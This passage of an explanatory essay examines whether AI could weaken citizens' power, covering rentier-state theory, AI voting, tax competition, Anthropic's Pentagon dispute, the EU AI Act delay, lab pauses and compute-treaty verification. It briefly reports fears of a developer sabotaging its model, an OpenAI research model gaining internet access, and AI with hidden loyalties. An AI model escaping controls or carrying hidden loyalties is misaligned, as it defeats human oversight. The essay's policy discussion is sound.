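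Buying a large stake might take a long time. If the AI in the example were worth 900 units and people spent 9 of their 55 units each year on its shares, they would need 50 years to own half of it. A government could avoid the wait by giving people shares, but only while voters could still make it do so. Ownership also may not preserve power for long. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution with great wealth and lost power to new industrialists.

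### Are AI-funded states like oil states?

A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue from abroad and needs little from its citizens. Drago and Laine think AI could put every government and large company in a similar position, which they call the intelligence curse. A government that earns its money from taxing workers has a financial reason to educate them, build roads and run fair courts. A government that earns its money from oil has less reason to do so, and the same might be true of one that earns it from AI. Countries can use up their oil, which gives their rulers some reason to prepare other industries, but AI will not run out.

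Oil states have a mixed record. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

Drago and Laine discuss research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would still work against a government with advanced AI. Under Oman's welfare state, far more children survived, but people were still not free, because the sultan could rule without their consent.

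Goldstein and Salib object that the comparison misuses rentier state theory. Hazem Beblawi, the economist who helped develop the theory in 1987, wrote about income from abroad that only a small part of the population helps to collect. He said that even a large income from inside the country was not enough to make a rentier state. Goldstein and Salib argue that taxes on AI would come from citizens or companies at home, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. A government would still need their cooperation, just as it now needs workers not to strike.

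This reply is right about Beblawi's definition but does not fully answer the worry. Income from abroad frees a ruler from depending on citizens because most of them play no part in producing it. Income from automated factories at home could have the same effect if few people owned them. Goldstein and Salib accept that ownership matters, and say politics could look very different depending on whether the government owned one dominant AI, a few companies competed, most people owned good AI, or AI agents owned themselves.

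They also argue that even narrow private ownership of AI need not make a democracy less responsive. If one company owned all the AI, voters could easily tax, regulate or expropriate it, because its owners would have so few votes. That might be true at an election. But if the government kept the company after taking it over, it would own the source of its income, as Gulf states own their oil, so voters would be safer if the government gave them the shares.

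Norway is the best example of a country that owns great natural wealth and remains free. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine note that Norway had a stable democracy, little corruption and a good civil service before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

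This is encouraging for countries that enter the AI era with strong institutions. But oil supplies only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norway still needs its people to work, so it does not show how a democracy would behave without that need.

### Do votes keep their force?

Goldstein and Salib also rely on selectorate theory, the model behind *The Dictator's Handbook*. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The winning coalition is about half the voters in a democracy, but it may be only a few generals and officials in a dictatorship.

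A leader who needs many supporters does better by providing public goods than by paying each supporter, as in the earlier example of the gold coins. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change this, since an elected leader would still have to win elections.

The theory explains how leaders spend money when they need many supporters, but not why a leader with automated police would accept losing an election. If such a leader needed only the people who controlled the machines, the theory would predict that the leader pays them generously and provides few public goods.

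Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites granted the vote to avoid revolution. This raises the same difficulty, because elites have less reason to keep a promise once revolution is impossible. Goldstein and Salib reply that revolution may remain possible, using Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis to suggest that cheap, powerful weapons could give governments more reason to fear their citizens. But, as with cheap armed drones, the same weapons could strengthen the case for mass surveillance.

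They also suggest that the AI agents working for a government might have goals of their own. If the agents were poor, they might press leaders for redistribution. This could restrain a dictator, but the bargaining power would belong to the AI agents, which might not demand rights for anyone else. This restraint would also fail if engineers succeeded in making AI obedient.

Retired people are better evidence that votes can work without strikes. They have no jobs to walk out of and few of them could fight, but democracies pay them large pensions because they vote. Their position still depends partly on other people's work. A government that wanted to cancel elections and pensions would need help from soldiers and civil servants. Many of them have retired parents, which gives them a reason to refuse that machines doing the same work would not have.

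Researchers have also debated whether voters could ever regain control if they lost it. Finnveden and colleagues argued that AGI could preserve a regime's values for millions of years if it served a dominant institution with no serious rivals. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution has ever been that dominant. They think elections, divided powers and individual rights help prevent one from forming, and they doubt that people with different values would agree to create one.

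This is a good reason to doubt that permanent rule by one regime is likely. It is a weaker reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument does not depend on a single dominant institution. A hundred rival governments could each come to need their citizens less, for the same reasons and at about the same time.

### Counting AI voters

Keeping votes effective would become harder if AI systems could vote too. Raising a human voter takes about 18 years, and parents have limited control over how their children vote. Companies can copy AI systems cheaply and train them to share their owners' opinions. If each AI system had one vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could win every election.

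Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that act for a particular person, because that person would in effect vote twice. For systems with goals of their own, they consider several rules:

- The law could limit AI votes to a fixed share of the total.
- It could limit how many copies an AI system makes.
- New copies could have to differ at random in their political views.
- New copies could have to hold basic liberal values.

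They would put many of these rules in the constitution, where an ordinary majority could not change them.

A limit on the AI share of the vote would protect people's influence only partly. Suppose 100 million people vote, and the law gives AI systems 25 million votes, a fifth of the total. If all the AI systems vote the same way, they can overturn any human majority smaller than 62.5 percent. Few winners of democratic elections get that large a share of the vote, so a company that had trained most of the AI voters could often choose the winner.

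Random differences would make such a bloc less likely, but someone would have to check that companies had made them random. Requiring liberal values would give great power to whoever defined them. A government would also need a way to decide whether a thousand copies of one program were one voter or a thousand, and to detect whether a system that claimed to be independent was secretly loyal to its maker.

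Goldstein and Salib say the right choice about AI voting depends partly on whether AI systems have well-being that matters morally. If they do not, refusing them the vote does not harm them. If they do, a permanent ban would leave them under a power they could not challenge, which is the kind of unfreedom Pettit describes.

### Keeping people useful and power divided

*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI income and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. It also says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Drago and Laine are more hopeful and propose a program with three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize.

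To avert catastrophes, Drago and Laine want governments to pay for defenses like those on Buterin's list and for using AI to rewrite insecure software. They also give a political reason for these measures: a large AI-enabled attack would probably lead frightened governments to put all advanced AI under central control, and preventing the attack would remove that excuse.

They base their hopes for diffusing AI on a lesson from *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could afford bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers. As armies grew, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

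Drago and Laine favor AI tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, models that a small business can train on its own knowledge, and computing power that people own. A baker with a private model of the local market, for example, would have something to sell that a large AI company lacked.

The comparison with iron has a serious limit, because AI may not need people. An iron spear needed a person to carry it, so a king who wanted a large army needed many people. A family with one computer would also be weak against a company with a million, even if both ran the same software.

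Drago and Laine accept that tools like these would only delay the loss of human work, but they think the delay would give people time to gain property and political protection. In April 2025, they calculated from existing trends that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. By late 2026, AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the delay may be shorter than they hoped.

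Drago also tried to put the idea into practice by co-founding Workshop Labs, which built AI models that served individual users. According to *Luke Drago*, a profile from the AI safety training program MATS, the company has since joined Thinking Machines, a larger AI developer. Small companies may find it hard to stay independent while building an alternative to the large ones, though this move does not show that the idea failed.

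Drago and Laine want to democratize institutions by bringing them closer to ordinary people. Carvalho suggests doing this by choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did. An AI company could not spend years winning the favor of a politician who had not yet been selected. But people with no experience of government would need advice in office, and much of it might come from AI.

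Carvalho also wants competition regulators to look beyond prices and market shares to who controls the economy. Suppose one person owns 51 percent of a company, which owns 51 percent of ten others, each of which owns 51 percent of ten more. That person controls all 111 companies but is entitled to only about 13 percent of the bottom hundred's profits. A regulator that looked at one industry at a time could miss how much that person controls.

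### When other countries tax less

A country might struggle to keep high taxes on AI if its rivals' taxes were lower. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI companies to fund a universal basic income could fall behind.

In the earlier example of two countries growing at different rates, the slower one could keep its policy unless a richer rival could threaten it. But a rival's low taxes could also draw away the slower country's companies. A strong defensive advantage would help the slower country resist the threat, but it wouldn't stop companies from leaving.

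Carvalho explains how companies can avoid a tax without moving their operations. An AI company assigns the rights to its model to a branch in a low-tax country, and that branch charges the company's other branches for using it. In the earlier example, AI earned 90 units. If the local branch sent 80 of them abroad as fees, a 50 percent tax would raise only 5, and everyone else would have 15 instead of 55. Carvalho expects countries outside the United States to have the most trouble, because many of the companies they needed to tax would be American.

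Carvalho proposes that other democracies develop AI that they own and control. This has become easier, since the best models that anyone could download in late 2026 were only a few months behind the best closed ones. A country that ran its own models would pay less in fees to foreign companies. But its government could still lose interest in its citizens, because cheap AI can replace workers just as well as expensive AI.

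Rich families might also avoid taxes by no longer buying and selling. In another of Carvalho's examples, a family that owns a car factory uses it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family sells no cars and pays no wages, so it owes no sales, payroll or income tax. A government could tax the land and the robots instead, but the family would need some income to pay the tax, and officials would need the power to collect it.

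*Liberalism Forever* does not answer the problem of tax competition between states, though Goldstein and Salib note that liberal countries have long kept high tax rates on top earners. Corporate taxes are a closer comparison, and the average rate in rich countries fell from about 32 percent in 2000 to about 24 percent in the early 2020s. Competition has pushed these taxes down without eliminating them. Data centers are also harder to move than profits, although companies can build the next one in a low-tax country.

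In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the agreement's main rules. Even if every country enforced the minimum, a 15 percent tax on the AI owners in the example would raise only 13.5 units, leaving everyone else with 23.5.

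## Can rivals hold back? Contracts, laws, pauses and state agreements (2025 to 2026)

Competition can weaken limits on AI, just as it can weaken taxes. In 2025 and 2026, an AI company refused to drop two limits on military use, the European Union postponed part of its AI law, two companies paused some of their work, and the American and Chinese governments began to discuss guardrails. Most of the restraint so far concerns safety, with much less progress on protecting people from their own governments.

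### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and hacking operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no way to stop it.

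In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, which is mainly a point about safety. His argument about surveillance also concerned liberty. AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that lawmakers never considered, so a promise to obey existing law may not protect them.

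Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat the same company as both essential and a danger to national security.

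Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic replied the same day that no punishment would change its position and that it would sue.

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the military fights, not "unelected tech executives". This objection is serious because a company that can decide what a government may do with essential software has power that voters do not control. In March, Anthropic answered that it had never wanted a part in military operations and objected only to two broad kinds of use. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the company had expected the Pentagon to call it for permission when an exception was needed. That would have given Anthropic some say during an emergency,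 though only over the two uses it had ruled out.

### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added two clauses on March 2. In May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

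| | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | How the company can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's terms** | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only |
| **OpenAI, February** | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines this | AI may not direct weapons alone where law or policy requires human control | Its own cloud, filters and staff |
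| **OpenAI, March** | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | Same as in February | Same, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
| **Eight companies, May** | "Lawful operational use"; other terms secret | "Lawful operational use"; other terms secret | Mostly secret |

OpenAI said its contract protected people better than Anthropic's had. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud, where its filters could detect forbidden uses, and would not put them on devices such as drones. The contract also refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood when OpenAI signed it, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits just by changing its policy. These are advantages over terms that Anthropic could not check. But the weapons clause forbids much less than Anthropic's did, because it lets the Pentagon decide through its policy when a human must be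 in control.

The first version of the surveillance clause also had a large gap. It covered only "private information", so it did not rule out using data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The March clauses filled much of it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Public criticism probably helped restore some of the protection that competition had weakened.

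In a July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received almost no details of the eight agreements. She cited reports that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its limits. If those reports are right, the Pentagon was deliberately using competition by showing each supplier that others would accept its terms.

Limits that companies set separately are weak when the buyer can choose among suppliers. Suppose five companies could supply what the Pentagon needs, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of insisting on a ban on mass surveillance. The chance that all five insist is about 33 percent, and the Pentagon may need only one that doesn't. The companies could agree to refuse together, but competition law might forbid it. A ban passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever company won the contract.

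A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not have the supply chain label, while taking the kind of work Anthropic was losing.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the label did not fit the law Hegseth had cited, and that he had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

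The evidence of a security threat was thin. The government first suggested that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but Anthropic had no access to the copies the Pentagon was running. The government then argued that the company might sabotage a future version. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

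The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed on September 25, in a case under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The judges voted two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting, to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). At a hearing in May, Katsas and the third judge, Neomi Rao, had already questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*,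 2026).

War seems to have made the judges more reluctant to intervene. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the same court had refused to suspend the label (D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a conflict. Hamilton had a similar fear in 1787, that danger from abroad would gradually weaken civil rights at home.

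On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favored the government. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) described a fast-tracked move to other suppliers. The administration seemed divided. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, held different positions.

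Both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, not whom it may watch. Lin noted that the Pentagon was always free to choose another company. A complete win for Anthropic would protect companies that criticize the government, but it would not stop the government from buying surveillance software elsewhere. The company showed that a firm can keep a limit under heavy pressure. It estimated that Hegseth's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might not have been able to take that risk.

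### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

"All lawful uses" permits much surveillance because American law has a gap. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. But phone apps also collect location data, and data brokers sell it. Government lawyers have argued that an agency can buy this data without a warrant, as any other customer can.

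American agencies have done this for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data, and the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed in 2024 that it bought some records of Americans' internet use. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required warrants for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

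Before AI, people had some protection because there was too much data to analyze by hand. Suppose an agency buys location data on 10 million people, and an analyst needs an hour to work out where one person lives, works and worships. Doing this for everyone would take 5,000 analysts about a year. At a cent per person, software could do it for $100,000. The purchase may be as legal as before, but the agency can now learn this about everyone in the data instead of a few suspects.

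OpenAI's March clauses address this directly, but much depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* warns that these words could greatly weaken the ban. For example, an analyst might ask AI to find everyone in a purchased dataset who had been near a foreign suspect. The software would have to examine the movements of thousands of Americans, but the Pentagon could say it had not deliberately tracked any of them, since its target was foreign. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that agencies often rely on purchased data, or on data they collect while watching someone else, to avoid stronger privacy rules.

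Rivalry between states explains only part of this surveillance. Since 2025, American immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street by their faces. They use it to enforce immigration law, and they would have the same reason to do so without any rivalry with China. A treaty that ended the AI race would not stop them from using it, though a law could.

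### Europe postpones its AI rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any American law in limiting how companies and governments may use AI. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets welfare payments or helps the police assess evidence. Developers must test these systems, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

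In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* package. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The main duties will now begin in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products will begin in August 2028.

The Commission cited practical problems and competitiveness. The bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines, and several countries had not yet chosen regulators, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing exactly what compliance required. On competitiveness, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, partly so that Europe could keep up in AI. The Commission presented its package as part of a wider effort to cut red tape and help European business.

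Competition was an important stated reason for the delay, but probably doesn't fully explain it. The missing standards would have been a problem even if no other country were developing AI. The rules also apply to any company that sells a high-risk system in Europe, wherever it is based, so an American maker of hiring software cannot undercut a European one there by ignoring them. European companies would be at a disadvantage mainly when they sold abroad, or if the costs of complying kept new companies from starting.

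The delay benefited the companies that make and use high-risk systems, including American ones. People who apply for jobs or benefits lost 16 months of protection. Some may lose it for longer, because a system already on sale when the duties begin usually has to meet them only if its maker later changes the design significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 might therefore escape the rules for years.

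Under pressure, the EU delayed the act's costly procedures but kept the parts that most directly protect liberty. Since February 2025, the act has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. It also tightly restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. The bans may be easier to defend than the procedures, because they need no technical standards and few European companies make money from what they forbid.

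### How much time does a pause buy?

Companies can also hold back without a law. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and its methods for making AI behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and smaller-scale research would continue.

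The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this delay would make AI with dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later. That is the effect on when such AI arrives, not how long Anthropic waits. The median means that the forecasters thought the true figure was about as likely to be higher as lower.

A six-week wait for a new model can delay AI research by only a few days. Suppose the model would speed up research by 5 percent, and researchers keep working as before while they wait. Waiting 42 days then sets research back by 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 days. These numbers are invented and are not the group's calculation. The loss would be larger if the model sped up research more, and smaller if the company used its idle chips for other experiments. If a rival would have reached the dangerous capabilities first anyway, Anthropic's delay might not postpone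 them at all.

The estimate does not measure how much safer Anthropic becomes in those six weeks. If its engineers fix a weakness that would have let spies steal the next model, the pause could be well worthwhile even if it barely changes the date. A pause could also matter more if rivals copied it. If every leading company took the same six weeks, none would lose its place. By early December, rivals had been given less than a week to respond.

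OpenAI had paused for a different reason, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. According to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it resumed with stricter rules, including training its most advanced models without live internet access. This shows that a leading company will sometimes stop after a scare, even with rivals close behind. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by pausing for 11 days, and losing control of a model could be disastrous for the company itself.

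These pauses are therefore weak evidence that companies would hold back to protect liberty. A company has selfish reasons to keep its AI from escaping or being stolen, but fewer to stop a customer from using it to watch other people. Pausing the next model also leaves the current ones in use, and those can already search millions of messages.

### Agreements between companies and between states

The White House tried to get rival companies to take precautions together. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are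 due by January 31, 2027.

If all six companies pay for audits, none falls behind the others, which is also the advantage of a shared warrant rule. But the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and an auditor who wants to keep a client may be reluctant to criticize it. Auditors could also look for AI with hidden loyalties, so that audits would protect people from a seizure of power as well as from accidents. Whether they do will depend partly on the minimum standards.

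The government can put pressure on a company that breaks a voluntary promise, because it is a large customer and can cause the company other problems. Anthropic's experience shows that the government can use the same pressure to remove a limit. The Pentagon still calls one of the six companies in the accord a supply chain risk.

The United States and China have agreed on less. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included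 this.

A channel for discussing incidents could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into the computers of a power company in the other, a quick explanation might stop the second government from treating the break-in as an attack. In Jervis's terms, this is assurance, which works best when neither side wants a fight.

Neither government has publicly offered in these talks to limit what it does to its own citizens. Surveillance does governments much less harm than an accidental war would, so they have less reason to limit it. China's leaders do not seem to want to follow a warrant rule even if the United States also followed one. The two governments may therefore be able to agree on safety while having little wish to negotiate limits on their surveillance.

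### How inspectors could check a limit on training

A serious agreement to slow down AI would need a way to catch cheating. Training a very advanced model takes a huge number of chips, which makes it much easier to detect than most software. If a treaty limited each training run to 10²⁷ calculations, a run at the limit would keep 100,000 modern chips busy for about 116 days, assuming each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. The chips would use roughly 150 to 200 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites could see the buildings and cooling equipment.

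Seeing a data center does not reveal what it is doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out:

1. Governments keep track of every advanced chip from the factory onward, so that inspectors know where to look.
2. Each chip regularly saves a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the model's contents.
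3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for training records that account for the fingerprints.
4. They repeat a small part of the training to check that it produces the same fingerprints.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by checking a small sample of chips. If a country has 10 million chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them (1 percent) for the run, inspectors who check 100 random chips a month for four months have a 98 percent chance of picking at least one of those 100,000. They have no chance if the run uses only chips they don't know about, so they first need a complete list of the country's chips.

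The fingerprints reveal almost no private information, but repeating part of the training could reveal more. The inspectors need some of the original data, which may include personal messages as well as trade secrets. One solution, another use of structured transparency, is to do the check on a sealed computer that reports only whether the fingerprints match. Both countries would have to trust that computer.

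Inspectors must also tell training apart from ordinary use, which involves customers' private conversations. They could often do this without reading the conversations by measuring how much data moves between chips, because training a large model usually requires far more of this traffic than answering customers' questions. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores. Much of this work looks like serving customers when viewed from outside, so inspectors might want to examine it more closely.

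The inspection burden will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the same model needed only 10,000 chips, the same sampling would catch the cheat only about 33 percent of the time, and inspectors would need ten times as many checks to match the earlier detection rate. If people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers, enforcing the treaty would mean inspecting homes, and it would begin to require the kind of surveillance that Bostrom described. An agreement on large data centers would be much less intrusive while it lasted.

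Checking a promise not to spy on citizens would be far harder, even today. Suppose 300 million people each send 50 messages a day, and each message contains about 50 words or word fragments. A fairly small AI model, with 10 billion adjustable numbers, needs about 20 billion calculations to read each word or fragment. Reading every message would take about 170 chips, which would fit in one room. Foreign inspectors sampling 10 million chips would almost certainly miss them, and if they found them, they would have to look at the messages to know what the chips were doing. A domestic court or parliamentary committee, however, could demand the search records, question officials and protect anyone who reported the program.
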